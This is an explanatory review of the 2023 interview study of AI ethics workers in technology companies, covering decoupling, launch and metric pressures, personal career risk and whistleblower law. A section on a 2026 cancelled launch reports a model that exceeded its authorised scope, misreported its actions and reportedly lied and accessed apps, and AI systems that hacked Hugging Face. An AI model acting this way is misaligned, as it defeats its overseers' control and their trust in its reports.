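# "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics": the 2023 study of ethics workers in technology companies

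## What the study asked and how it was done

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is an interview study of people employed by technology companies to bring ethical principles into the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Sanna J. Ali, Angèle Christin and Riitta Katila of Stanford University and Andrew Smart of Google Research published it at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) in Chicago in June 2023. Ali and colleagues found that companies professed a commitment to ethical AI but gave little authority to the people responsible for it, who therefore had to win over product teams one by one. Launch deadlines, performance metrics and frequent reorganisations made their work harder, and those who raised serious problems risked their careers.

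Companies call this field responsible AI (RAI). The people in it have titles such as researcher, engineer or programme manager, and "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" calls them all ethics workers.

### Principles, ethics teams and the charge of ethics washing

The study came after several years of public anger at technology companies. Polls had shown falling trust in the sector in the United States and elsewhere. The *Financial Times* picked "techlash" as the word that best summed up 2018. That was the year of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. Congress called executives to testify, first about election misinformation and later about anti-competitive conduct.

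Companies responded by publishing AI principles, pledging to uphold values such as fairness, transparency and accountability. They hired social scientists and engineers to work on ethics. They released software toolkits for checking whether a model treats some groups of people worse than others, and described their progress in blog posts and webinars. Critics soon called this ethics washing, which the journalist Khari Johnson defined in 2019 as inventing or overstating a company's concern for AI that works fairly for everyone. Some scholars argued that companies were taming ethics by bringing it in-house, where they could use it to protect their reputations. Others found the principles too vague to bind anyone. Daniel Greene, Anna Lauren Hoffmann and Luke Stark objected that many such statements rest on the assumption that companies will build the technology whatever happens.

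Most of this dispute concerned what companies had published, and few researchers had studied how ethics work was done inside them. Kenneth Holstein and colleagues asked practitioners which tools they lacked. Sasha Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed algorithm auditors and found that 80% had made recommendations that nobody carried out, but did not investigate the organisational reasons. Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd came closer to an organisational explanation, tracing the trouble to the industry's common faith in technical solutions, meritocracy and markets. Ali and colleagues wanted to move from these general beliefs to the concrete obstacles that ethics workers face day to day.

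### Decoupling

The paper's central concept, decoupling, comes from the sociology of organisations. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) asked why so many organisations have elaborate formal structures (departments, programmes, written policies) that correspond poorly to what their staff do. They argued that organisations adopt these structures because society regards them as proper, and gain legitimacy and resources by having them, whether or not the structures improve the work. But the structures often conflict with the practical demands of the work, and close inspection would document the conflict. Managers therefore let the structures and the work diverge, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They delegate to professionals and avoid inspecting the work closely, while goals become vague and evaluation becomes ceremonial. Meyer and Rowan gave the example of hospitals,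 which treat patients and try to ignore data on how many they cure.

Ali and colleagues explain the idea with the example of a school principal who introduces a policy to improve teaching. The principal is seldom in the classroom, so the teachers may not follow the policy. Even if they do, the school may play down its measures of achievement, so nobody finds out whether the pupils are learning more.

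The example contains two gaps that *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes. In policy–practice decoupling, a policy exists on paper but staff do not carry it out, as when the principal's plan never reaches the classroom. In means–ends decoupling, staff carry out the policy, but it has little connection to its goal, as when every lesson follows the plan and the pupils do no better. Bromley and Powell argued that attention to the first gap had hidden the second, which they thought more widespread and more consequential. They expected the second gap to make organisations more complicated, keep them constantly reforming and draw resources away from their core goals.

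Studies of means-ends decoupling use the word "ends" in two senses. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, measure a practice against the main purpose of the organisation, so a recycling scheme can run well and still count as decoupled because it does little for the business. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, a review of 60 articles, measure it mostly against the aim of the policy itself. One of their cases is the British police service, which adopted part-time working but gained only marginally more part-time posts. The difference matters considerably for AI ethics, because a fairness review might fail to make a product fairer, or it might succeed and remain a side issue for a company whose business depends on launching products. Ali and colleagues use the concept in both senses, referring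 in one place to policies loosely tied to outcomes and in another to reforms cut off from the firm's core tasks.

Ali and colleagues' case for applying means–ends decoupling to AI ethics starts from a change that Bromley and Powell described. As the public demands more transparency, a policy that exists only on paper comes to look like a moral failure, so organisations have reason to implement something, whether or not it works. According to Ali and colleagues, Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling where outcomes are hard to measure, where people inside the organisation champion a cause that comes from outside, and where the organisation's surroundings are fragmented, so that it answers to demands based on different logics. Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a good candidate without going through these conditions one by one, but their paper contains the material to do so. Fairness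 has no agreed measure, ethics workers are insiders who take up a public concern, and the companies organise themselves around product innovation while critics press them about justice.

The fit seems good on all three counts, which makes decoupling likely but does not establish that it occurred. The theory itself is also disputed. In *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, Haack and Schoeneborn (2014) criticised an article by Frank Wijen that used the distinction to study sustainability standards. Jabbouri and colleagues describe the exchange as a disagreement about how far one can combine the view that organisations and their goals are social constructions with a functionalist view, in which a practice either achieves its goal or does not. The same difficulty arises in AI ethics, because to say that a company's practices fail to achieve their goals, one needs some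 independent idea of what those goals are, and Ali and colleagues themselves describe computing ethics as vague and contested.

Decoupling also differs from ethics washing in that it requires no intent to deceive. A company engaged in ethics washing invents or exaggerates a concern. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people show in formal structures is "in no way fraudulent", and that people in decoupled organisations often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right. Since the formal rules cannot coordinate the work, staff coordinate it informally, and getting along with others becomes a valuable skill.

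This is close to what the 2023 study reports of ethics workers, but Ali and colleagues go further than their source. They argue that change is more likely to come from individuals because decoupling weakens outside pressure, and they support this with a phrase from the 1977 article about the "networks of social behavior and relationships" that make up an organisation. Meyer and Rowan use the phrase to contrast the effects of such networks with the effects of institutional rules, and they make no claim there about who brings change. Their inference leads Ali and colleagues to treat ethics workers as ethics entrepreneurs, people who must win change by persuasion because they lack formal support.

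### The interviews

The researchers began by reading the literature and spending about 40 hours in 2022 at public talks, conferences and webinars on AI ethics, online and in person. Their introduction also mentions industry workshops and training programmes. They do not report watching a product team at work.

The researchers then built a spreadsheet of 85 professionals to interview, adding names as they went to vary position, social background and type of company. After writing to these people, they asked participants for referrals (snowball sampling) and followed suggestions from LinkedIn's recommendation algorithm. In all, they contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25. Most were current or former ethics workers at technology companies, and some were academics or consultants. Four worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. The researchers included them to hear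 from the kind of colleague ethics workers have to persuade.

Ali conducted every interview herself by video call, and each lasted 30 to 70 minutes. The interviews were semi-structured, meaning that she prepared topics but could depart from them. She recorded 21 of the interviews. The other four participants refused to be recorded because they thought it might endanger their positions, so the authors worked from detailed notes instead. The authors changed the names of all participants and their companies in the paper.

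Of the 25 participants, 24 had graduate degrees, in fields from computer science to the humanities. Sixty per cent identified as men and about half as white; the others were Asian or Pacific Islander, South Asian, Middle Eastern and Black. Most were between their late twenties and mid-forties. They worked at technology and consulting firms with about 6,000 to hundreds of thousands of employees. Some of these firms had dedicated responsible AI teams. At others, the work was done within Trust and Safety, the department that deals with abuse of a company's products, or within civic integrity teams, which usually focus on elections.

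Separately, the researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew personally at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their firm. Six replies from personal contacts are only anecdotal evidence, and the researchers leave the question to future work.

Ali's questions were fairly open and covered tools, dealings with colleagues and the structure of the organisation. The researchers analysed the answers using what the sociologists Iddo Tavory and Stefan Timmermans call abductive analysis, in which the researcher moves between the data and existing theory in search of the best explanation of the findings. They first read the answers without a fixed theory and noted the structural problems that emerged, then reread them with decoupling and related ideas in mind. Because many participants liked to theorise about their field, the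 researchers also tracked which statements described personal experience and which were general commentary.

This procedure suits a little-studied subject because it allows for unexpected answers. It does not test the theory, because the researchers went back to the data looking for decoupling, and a different framework might have fit the same interviews equally well. A reader who suspected ethics washing, or who saw only the usual competition for staff and time, could find support in many of the same passages. The paper describes no coding scheme and no check by a second reader, either of which would have made it easier to judge how well the transcripts support the interpretation.

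### Limits of the design

Twenty-five interviews can show how a process works. For example, a participant's account of a willing team setting a recommendation aside because a launch was close shows that this happens and by what steps. But the sample is not enough to establish how often it happens, or whether it is more common in some kinds of company than in others. Even within the sample, frequencies are hard to recover because "Walking the Walk of AI Ethics" mostly refers to "many" or "multiple" participants and gives no numbers.

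Bromley and colleagues used a design that does allow counting. They started from the tax records of 7,106 charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, contacted 264 at random and interviewed the leaders of 200, a response rate of 76%. This let them report that 93 of the 200 had a strategic plan or were writing their first. No comparable register of ethics workers exists, so Ali and colleagues could hardly have drawn a random sample. They sought variety instead, so complaints that recur across roles and firms carry some weight, although referrals tend to lead to people who know one another and may share a view of the industry. Nobody in their study worked for a small start-up.

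Who declined matters more than how many did. Many of those who refused cited non-disclosure agreements, advice from company lawyers or worries about privacy; others gave no reason. If the people with the worst experiences were also the least free to talk, the paper understates the problems. It could just as conceivably overstate them, because someone content in the job has little reason to spend an hour with a researcher, whereas a person who has left in frustration may welcome the chance. Ali also told participants that the study was about organisational "barriers and challenges". That wording could have made obstacles look larger than they would in an interview about the job as a whole, but it is less likely to have produced the particular obstacles that people named.

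Smart's job at Google Research might have softened the study's treatment of large companies, or made participants from rival firms more guarded if they knew of it. But a colleague from the industry can also catch misunderstandings that outsiders would miss. Only Ali spoke with the participants, and the authors do not say whether Smart saw the transcripts. A seed grant from Stanford's Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence institute (HAI) funded the study. A university grant frees researchers from having to please the firms they study, though an institute with HAI's mission may be readier to fund work that finds fault with current practice. Nothing in the paper suggests that either connection shaped the results.

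The paper has no limitations section, so readers must work out the study's limitations themselves. The omission does the most harm in the abstract, which describes what "workers experience" in such general terms that a hurried reader could take it for a finding about the whole industry.

Demonstrating means–ends decoupling requires showing that staff carried out an ethics policy and that the products were no better for it. Ali and colleagues did not examine products or measure outcomes. Their interviews are mainly evidence about whether anyone acted on the policy or the advice at all. The accounts they heard of teams that had no time for a recommendation fit policy–practice decoupling at least as well as means–ends decoupling, which they thought more likely.

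## Ethics entrepreneurs and the three obstacles they met

Most of the ethics workers in the study got along well with the engineers and product managers they advised. Kate, a PhD student who had held ethics-related jobs at several companies, said everyone was happy to help. Others were pleasantly surprised by their reception, and one noted that the public had become more aware of the harms of AI over the previous five years. Yet product teams carried out only some of the ethics workers' recommendations, and which ones they chose could depend on personal interests and office politics.

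Ali and colleagues attribute this gap between goodwill and results to a lack of active support from senior managers. Leaders had allowed ethics teams to form but had mostly not given them a budget, a required place in product development or the power to demand changes. Ethics workers had to rely on persuasion instead, which is why the researchers call them ethics entrepreneurs.

### From institutional to ethics entrepreneur

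The term "ethics entrepreneur" adapts "institutional entrepreneur", which Ali and colleagues take from the sociologist Paul DiMaggio. He argued in 1988 that new institutions arise when organised people with enough resources see them as a chance to advance interests they value highly. These people have to break with an organisation's prevailing rules and then get others to accept a replacement as normal, which takes allies, but they do not have to found a company. In a technology company, the prevailing rule might be that a product is ready once it meets its performance targets. An ethics worker might want to add that it must work about equally well for different groups of users.

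The study uses the concept of "theorization", from a 2002 article by Royston Greenwood, Roy Suddaby and C. R. Hinings, to describe how ethics workers win allies. Theorization here means naming a failing in the organisation and then justifying a remedy. For example, an ethics worker might name a failing by telling a team that its speech recognition software often misunderstands one group of speakers. She must then convince the team that a particular remedy, such as recording more speakers from that group, is more appropriate than carrying on as before.

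DiMaggio's definition fits ethics workers awkwardly because his entrepreneurs have sufficient resources, which ethics workers notably lack. They have expertise and contacts, but these rarely got them more than a chance to be heard. In the interviews, ethics workers describe many attempts to persuade a team but hardly any that permanently changed a company's rules. The concept is more useful for describing what ethics workers attempt than for explaining how they could succeed.

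Metcalf, Moss and boyd had earlier written about "ethics owners", the people responsible for ethics inside companies. An ethics owner can also be an ethics entrepreneur, a term that describes how someone has to work when they have that responsibility without authority.

Ali and colleagues also contrast their concept with the charge of ethics washing, which they consider too simple because individuals do get some changes made. This is a good reply to the view that corporate ethics work is all show, but it answers the charge itself less well, since a company can exaggerate its concern in public while a few of its employees fix real problems. The researchers even suggest that companies may have intended the role to be symbolic.

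Technology companies tend to have flat structures, where people get things done through influence more than rank, and earlier studies found that advocates for privacy and security also relied on persuasion. Having to persuade colleagues is therefore not in itself a sign that a company neglects ethics. But persuasion often failed even with people who already agreed, and that needs explaining.

### Goodwill without authority

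Sienna, a social scientist who had worked at two large technology companies, said that neither the law nor research gave a clear account of what fairness requires. That made it hard to argue that a company must take any specific step. Morgan, a former engineer and ethics worker, said that sometimes no vice-president would support the ethics team when it objected to a launch. Ayesha, a PhD student who had worked at several companies, acknowledged that her team would not have existed without some support from above. But she wanted leaders to provide time and staff, require reviews early in development and let ethics workers insist on changes before a launch.

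Without these powers, ethics workers studied the people they had to convince. Dave, who worked in Trust and Safety, tried to find out whether one person on a team had unusual influence. He then worked out with the team's manager and an engineer who knew the team who should attend his presentation of the results. Ayesha had to ration her requests to engineers because she depended on them to get anything done, and messaging them too often would damage the relationship. A correction to a product could therefore depend on one engineer's patience.

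Some colleagues became defensive. Others acknowledged a criticism but said they would not act on it, or tried to hand all the work to the ethics worker, even though only the product team knew the model well enough to do it. Ethics workers therefore spent their time on teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on the rest. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it probably means that the teams least concerned about causing harm receive the least scrutiny.

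Siva, a director at a large technology company who did not work on responsible AI, said in an interview for the study that he had never needed the company's fairness team. He argued that a small team could not keep auditing every product, and that each product team had its own standards, launch reviews and launch metrics. He said he had never noticed a fairness problem close to a launch or afterwards, and credited good management. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues treat the interview as first-hand evidence of a lack of buy-in.

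One director cannot represent a whole class of managers. Siva also had a point about scale, since a handful of specialists cannot examine everything a large company releases, so product teams will have to do some of the checking. But a team that checks only its launch metrics will miss any bias those metrics do not measure, and its managers may then sincerely believe there is none.

### Launches

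Product managers control most of what an ethics worker needs. A fairness evaluation takes staff time, and if it uncovers a problem, the team may have to relabel its data or collect a new dataset. When the company had set no money aside for this, ethics workers sometimes asked the product team to pay for it from its project budget, even though the work might delay the team's launch.

Sam, who had left a large technology company for a non-profit, found teams open to her suggestions, but they told her they had no time because they had to launch. Ali and colleagues attribute this pressure to leaders who set launch dates to beat investors' expectations with frequent new products. They also point to corporate values such as "move fast" at Meta and "bias for action" at Amazon.

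Late reviews made the conflict worse. Participants had good experiences when a team consulted them at the design stage, because their advice could still shape the product. But teams often came to them only after training a model, shortly before release. If they raised a serious criticism then, the team had to rush to fix the problem before the deadline, if it could be fixed at all. Gabriel, an ethics worker with a background in philosophy, thought earlier contact would remove most of the anger and wondered why teams came so late.

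Ali and colleagues suggest that ethics and product development stay apart because they follow separate logics. A simpler explanation is that nothing obliged the teams to come earlier, and busy teams put off whatever they can. The interviews fit both explanations. A rule about timing would help a good deal if the simpler explanation is right, but if the two activities do follow separate logics, teams would probably treat the rule as a formality.

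Some ethics workers tried to reduce the burden by building automated tools that teams could use with little effort. Others changed how they described the problem. Kate picked up a team's jargon and very rarely said "fairness" or "ethics", which she considered loaded words. She offered instead to help make a better product, which in her experience everyone could support. This is an example of theorization, because she presented an ethical failing as a defect and its remedy as ordinary engineering.

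Kate's approach works when harm and poor quality coincide, as with speech software that misunderstands some of its customers. It helps little when a product causes harm while working as intended. Several participants described an ethical problem whose best solution was not to use AI for the feature at all, which a product manager would not see as improving the feature. The approach may also leave a team's priorities unchanged. If the engineers never learn that they have fixed a fairness problem, someone will have to persuade them again next time.

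### Metrics

Many companies use a North Star metric, such as revenue or monthly users, as their main measure of success, and give each team smaller targets alongside it. Dave said that however much people wanted to do a good job, their quarterly goals would get in the way. Someone had advised him early on that everything would change if he could get the chief executive to tie one of the North Star metrics to ethics or fairness. None of the companies in the study appears to have done so.

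Product teams often feared that a fairness intervention would make their model less accurate or cost them revenue, so ethics workers spent time reassuring them in advance. Dave often encountered this fear but had not seen the suggested interventions make a model worse in practice. That is one person's experience, and the effect of a fairness intervention will vary with the model and the definition of fairness.

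James's account shows most clearly how metrics can prevent a recommendation from being adopted. As a PhD student, he interned at a large company whose business depended on engagement, meaning users' attention and activity. His team studied whether the company should make its AI products more responsible by adding friction, meaning deliberate obstacles that slow users down. To get such a measure accepted, the team had to find concrete evidence that linked the platform to real-world harm and showed that the company would lose more money by leaving the product alone than by throttling it. James did not think he saw any such evidence there, and the company's data systems were poorly suited to the research that might have produced it.

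A company can add friction for some users and count the lost engagement within days, but harm outside the platform may take months to appear and usually has several causes. Since James's team had to prove its case and the other side did not, this uncertainty favoured the existing product. Even with perfect evidence, harm to outsiders would have counted only if it cost the company money.

Several participants responded by trying to define metrics for fairness or ethics. Ali and colleagues, following Bromley and Powell, worry that ethics workers will spend time measuring something that may not be measurable when they could be introducing practices likely to help. But a company that rewards measurable results will tend to overlook goals that have no metric, so ethics workers could not simply refuse to measure.

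Even with a metric, teams still had to decide what score was good enough. One participant recommended fairness toolkits, software that shows how well a model performs for different demographic groups. Engineers asked him, "What's the threshold?" and wanted to know whether it was 80% or 85%. Often neither the law nor research offered a clear answer.

An invented example shows why. Suppose a model gives the right answer for 95% of people in group A and 85% of people in group B. A company could apply any of three rules, which are also invented:

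| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model must be right for at least 80% of each group | The lower figure is 85% | Pass |
| Group B's figure must be at least 80% of group A's | 85 ÷ 95 ≈ 89% | Pass |
| The gap must be at most five percentage points | 95 − 85 = 10 points | Fail |

The model and the data are the same each time. Someone who compared error rates instead would find that the model is wrong for 5% of group A and 15% of group B. Before choosing a rule, the company has to decide what it owes to group B, an ethical question it can't answer with any toolkit.

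A fixed threshold can also encourage the wrong remedy. The engineers could make the model worse for group A, so that it was right for only 90% of them. This would shrink the gap to five points and let the model pass all three rules without helping anyone in group B.

### Reorganisations

Several participants mentioned frequent reorganisations of their own teams or the teams they worked with, and some said these were stressful for product teams too. Ali and colleagues connect the practice with Agile, a style of software development in which teams split work into small tasks, release often and change direction as needed. James thought managers had extended the idea to people, adjusting the company's structure as they would test versions of a website and keeping whatever seemed to improve the metrics.

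The only detailed account again comes from a man who had three bosses during a three-month internship. He could not access knowledge that would have helped him do his job and avoid repeating projects others had already tried. The researchers add that a reorganisation could break up the relationships on which ethics workers depend, but they describe no case of this. They report no workaround.

This finding has the weakest evidence of the three. An intern has few relationships to lose and little time to learn a company's history under any manager, so James's experience may not generalise to permanent staff. The mechanism is still plausible, because an official with the power to block a launch keeps that power when a new product manager arrives, whereas Dave would have to find out again who had influence on the team. Reorganisations disrupt everyone's work, but they should disrupt it most for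 people who rely on personal trust. Testing this would require following ethics workers through a reorganisation and comparing them with colleagues who have formal authority.

### Which kind of decoupling?

Ali and colleagues call AI ethics a prime candidate for means–ends decoupling, in which staff carry out a policy that does little for its goal. Siva's case looks more like policy–practice decoupling because, as far as the interview shows, the company had a fairness team and his part of the business did not use it. He spoke of standards, reviews and metrics but never said that any of them dealt with fairness. His case would fit means–ends decoupling if his teams had performed fairness checks in their launch reviews and biased products had passed anyway.

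Even that label assumes that the company had a policy for Siva to ignore. His remark that consulting the fairness team was "not how [the company] works" suggests that the team may have offered a voluntary service. If so, he broke no internal rule, and the gap was between whatever the company had promised in public and what it required of its managers. The difference matters because a company with a neglected rule needs to enforce it, while a company without one must first decide whether to adopt one.

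The material on metrics is closer to what Ali and colleagues meant. Ethics workers who spend their time measuring fairness are carrying out a policy, but their work may not make the products fairer.

### A cancelled launch at OpenAI

The study contains no account of an ethics worker stopping a launch, but a case from 2026 shows that a company can stop one after a poor result in internal tests. According to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that, for safety reasons, it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one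 on staying within its authorised scope and one on reporting its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

Formal authority may have played a part. In its safety overview of an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which implies that staff could not use a model until it passed. Sam's colleagues faced no such barrier. But this check applies to use inside the company, not public release. Jain's explanation also does not make clear whether the safety staff could have stopped the launch against product managers' wishes, or whether senior executives made the decision.

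Outside events had meanwhile made OpenAI more cautious. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had paused the training of new models for two weeks after its AI systems hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It used the pause to strengthen its monitoring and isolate its testing environments. In August it also paused some model work over safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the company was then preparing for an expected stock market listing. Sociologists of organisations distinguish such shocks from the efforts of insiders as sources of change, but the two are hard to separate here. Cancelling a model may also have hurt OpenAI less than usual. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, noted that the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models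 the week before.

The case also concerned safety rather than fairness. The evaluators could use the previous model as an obvious standard of comparison, so they could answer the engineers' question about the threshold. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its actions is also a worse product for almost every customer, the kind of problem that Kate could have presented as a matter of quality. Ethics workers would face a harder test with a model that worked well on average but badly for one small group.

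## Risk to individual workers and the remedies proposed

Ali and colleagues found that ethics workers in the companies they studied could damage their own careers by pressing hard about a problem, such as a product that fails one small group of users. They call this the individualisation of risk, because the risk of raising a problem moves from the organisation to the person who raises it.

### How the risk becomes personal

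According to the study, managers are likely to assess staff on launches and the company's main metrics, and promotions depend on those assessments. An ethical problem that delays a launch therefore threatens the prospects of the whole product team. The team has little reason to look for such problems, and usually no procedure requires it to. Anyone who raises one anyway acts on her own initiative and has to win the argument alone. An ethics worker who asks for a delay can look like an obstacle, unlike a security tester, whose job is to report flaws.

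Sam, whose colleagues told her they had no time for her suggestions, said that calling loudly for more brakes "was a risky thing to do". Doing so was not part of the process, so she had to appeal to senior managers.

Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company. He realised that if a problem surfaced around a launch, he would be the one to see it and would "basically need to be the whistle-blower". He saw no protections for himself and left. He also objected that companies expected ethics workers to tell teams to abandon a product when they were often too junior to make that decision. A law against retaliation would not address this second complaint, which only the company can resolve, by giving the decision to someone senior.

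Even people who agreed to an interview worried about being quoted or identified, especially if they still worked in the industry. Their caution suggests the fear was real, though employees in many industries would hesitate to discuss their employer with a researcher.

All this is evidence of the harm that workers expect. No participant quoted in the paper describes losing a job or a promotion for raising an ethical problem, and the researchers had no data on careers. The argument does not depend on such cases, because fear alone can keep people quiet. But the interviews cannot establish how often companies punish workers who speak up.

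### Do marginalised workers bear more of the risk?

Ali and colleagues argue that the risk is especially severe for workers from marginalised backgrounds. This could be because they speak up more often or because they face worse consequences each time they do.

Ayesha, who is Black, mostly described the first. In her experience, the people most invested in the work had marginalised identities, and having experienced discrimination made the work feel different. She often felt obliged to speak up when she thought something terrible was happening, in her team or elsewhere in the company. She also described hostile reactions, some of which reminded her of white supremacist threads on Reddit. She felt that in her position she could not just shut such remarks down and had to stay diplomatic.

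Dave, a white man, felt the pressure too, but many participants thought that marginalised people felt it more often. The study did not systematically compare groups, so it does not show how large the difference is or whether raising the same objection has worse consequences for one person than for another.

Many participants also cited Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist who left Google in December 2020. According to Fortune (2020), she said Google fired her over a message to an internal email list for women and allies, in which she accused the company of giving lip service to diversity. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had offered to resign and the company had accepted. In Business Insider's *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, Gebru replied that she had not resigned, but had asked for "simple conditions" and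 said she would respond after her vacation. The Columbia Journalism Review reported that the dispute began with a research paper that the company rejected as unsatisfactory, and that more than 1,500 academic researchers protested her departure.

Gebru and Google agree that she set conditions but disagree about whether she had resigned, and neither account shows how Google would have treated a white man who wrote the same messages. The case is better evidence of deterrence than of unequal treatment. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reported that Gebru believed Google meant to warn other employees against speaking up, and the participants who mentioned her had evidently taken her case as a warning.

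A later survey seems at first to contradict the claim about marginalised workers. For *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 software practitioners through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In a second round of recruitment, they sought out women, people of colour and people from the Global South. The questions about influence went to the 123 respondents who said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Of these, 75 felt that their employer valued their opinions on such issues. Of the 121 who answered another question, 30 said they could rarely or never intervene. Women were more likely than men to feel valued, and Black respondents more likely than White ones. Black respondents also reported more often that their views had influenced the final product.

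However, the two largest groups in the sample were 62 white men from the Global North and 61 Black women from the Global South, so the survey can hardly separate the effect of race from that of country. Olson and colleagues suggest that the 72 South African practitioners help explain the result, citing the country's more inclusive corporate governance and Ubuntu, a philosophy of communal responsibility. A Black woman at a South African company may not belong to a minority there, so her experience is a poor guide to Ayesha's.

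The survey also had no questions about retaliation, promotion or dismissal. People can change a product and still suffer for it, so the results neither support nor weaken the claim about unequal risk. The finding that women more often took their views to senior colleagues fits Ayesha's account of who speaks up, but it has the same problem with country.

In the survey, 103 of 180 respondents said that quality standards counted most when their employer developed new features, and only 22 said that release deadlines did. Of those 22, 14 said that this priority interfered with ethical considerations. Deadlines may therefore come first in fewer workplaces than the interviews with ethics workers suggest, but cause harm where they do come first.

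Speaking up can also wear people down, even when nobody retaliates. For the doctoral dissertation *Beyond the Algorithm*, Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine AI practitioners, several of whom described what they called ethical fatigue. One was tired of bringing up fairness in meetings that always ended with performance targets and deadlines. Women and members of racial minorities described a heavier strain when colleagues expected them to speak for inclusion in otherwise uniform teams, and one participant spoke of becoming "the conscience in the room". This supports Ayesha's account, but nine interviews are too few for a real comparison. Malone-Gawu had also chosen a theory of overlapping social disadvantages as her framework, so she was looking for such differences.

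### Moving the burden to the organisation

A few participants worked at companies that had begun to require ethics review. Product teams there had to complete an impact assessment at the start of development. If the assessment identified a "sensitive use", a committee had to review and approve the product. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an article about the study, gives bail and sentencing as examples of such uses. Under this arrangement, Sam would not have had to call for a slowdown, because the product team would have had to describe the risks itself and a committee would have made the decision.

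The interviewees doubted that the checklists that come with such a process would correct a product, but thought they could alert experts, who would then talk to the team in more depth. Ali told Stanford HAI that a team might tick the steps it was willing to take and ignore those that required hard thought. A company could then carry out every review without making its products fairer, which would be a clear example of means–ends decoupling.

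Many participants said formal checks had worked in privacy and security. But advocates in those fields still depend on persuasion, so formal review would probably reduce the burden on individual workers without removing it.

Like Ayesha, Ali wanted ethics workers to have the authority to require changes. But if a company gave this authority to someone as junior as Dave felt he was, that person would have to answer for every delayed launch and might face more pressure.

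Some interviewees suggested rewards, such as an "ethics champion" bonus for a team that makes a product less biased or abandons one with a serious problem. Ali thought companies would probably keep releasing products frequently, so she saw incentives as a realistic way to bring ethics into early discussions. A bonus would address the first step of the argument, how companies judge their staff. But managers would have no agreed measure of fairness for deciding which teams had earned it.

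Companies can adopt all these measures voluntarily and drop them when they become inconvenient. Six months after the study, its researchers, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), argued in the policy brief *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* that government regulation would push leaders to take ethics seriously, especially if it carried financial penalties. They also recommended making ethics work compulsory early in a project. Accepted standards could help workers oppose a new use of AI altogether.

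The interviewees wanted regulation partly for its clarity. Khan, who had worked for many years at a large technology company, said the field still had to define what makes something socially beneficial. Without legal standards, employees had to decide for themselves whether they could release a model that helped everyone but helped some groups more.

Some participants feared that uniform rules could make matters worse, for example by forcing every platform to collect demographic information about its users. In the brief, Ali and colleagues added that official toolkits and numerical thresholds could backfire, because a measure that suits one product may mislead in another. But engineers who wanted clarity had asked for such a threshold. One possible solution is a law that specifies who must review a product, when, and who decides, but lets the reviewers choose how to measure fairness. Companies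 could still treat the reviews as a formality.

The brief also called on companies and governments to strengthen whistleblower protection, but did not specify who should qualify or what they should be able to report. In the paper, the researchers had warned against relying on individuals at all and favored collective action and structural reform. Whistleblower protection makes it less risky to raise concerns, but product teams can still ignore them.

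### What whistleblower law covers

California has since written whistleblower rules specifically for AI companies. *California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to frontier developers, which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It mainly protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent the report. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with power to investigate, but the list does not include journalists.

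The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

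Within these limits the protection is fairly strong. Once an employee shows that their report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee who used it monthly updates on the investigation. From 2027 the attorney general must report annually on the disclosures received, which should show how much employees use the law.

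The burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the discrimination.

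The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identifies several gaps in the California law. It is unclear how many employees the law covers, and it excludes contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing. The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of the law, though an employee can also sue for damages. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies for protection.

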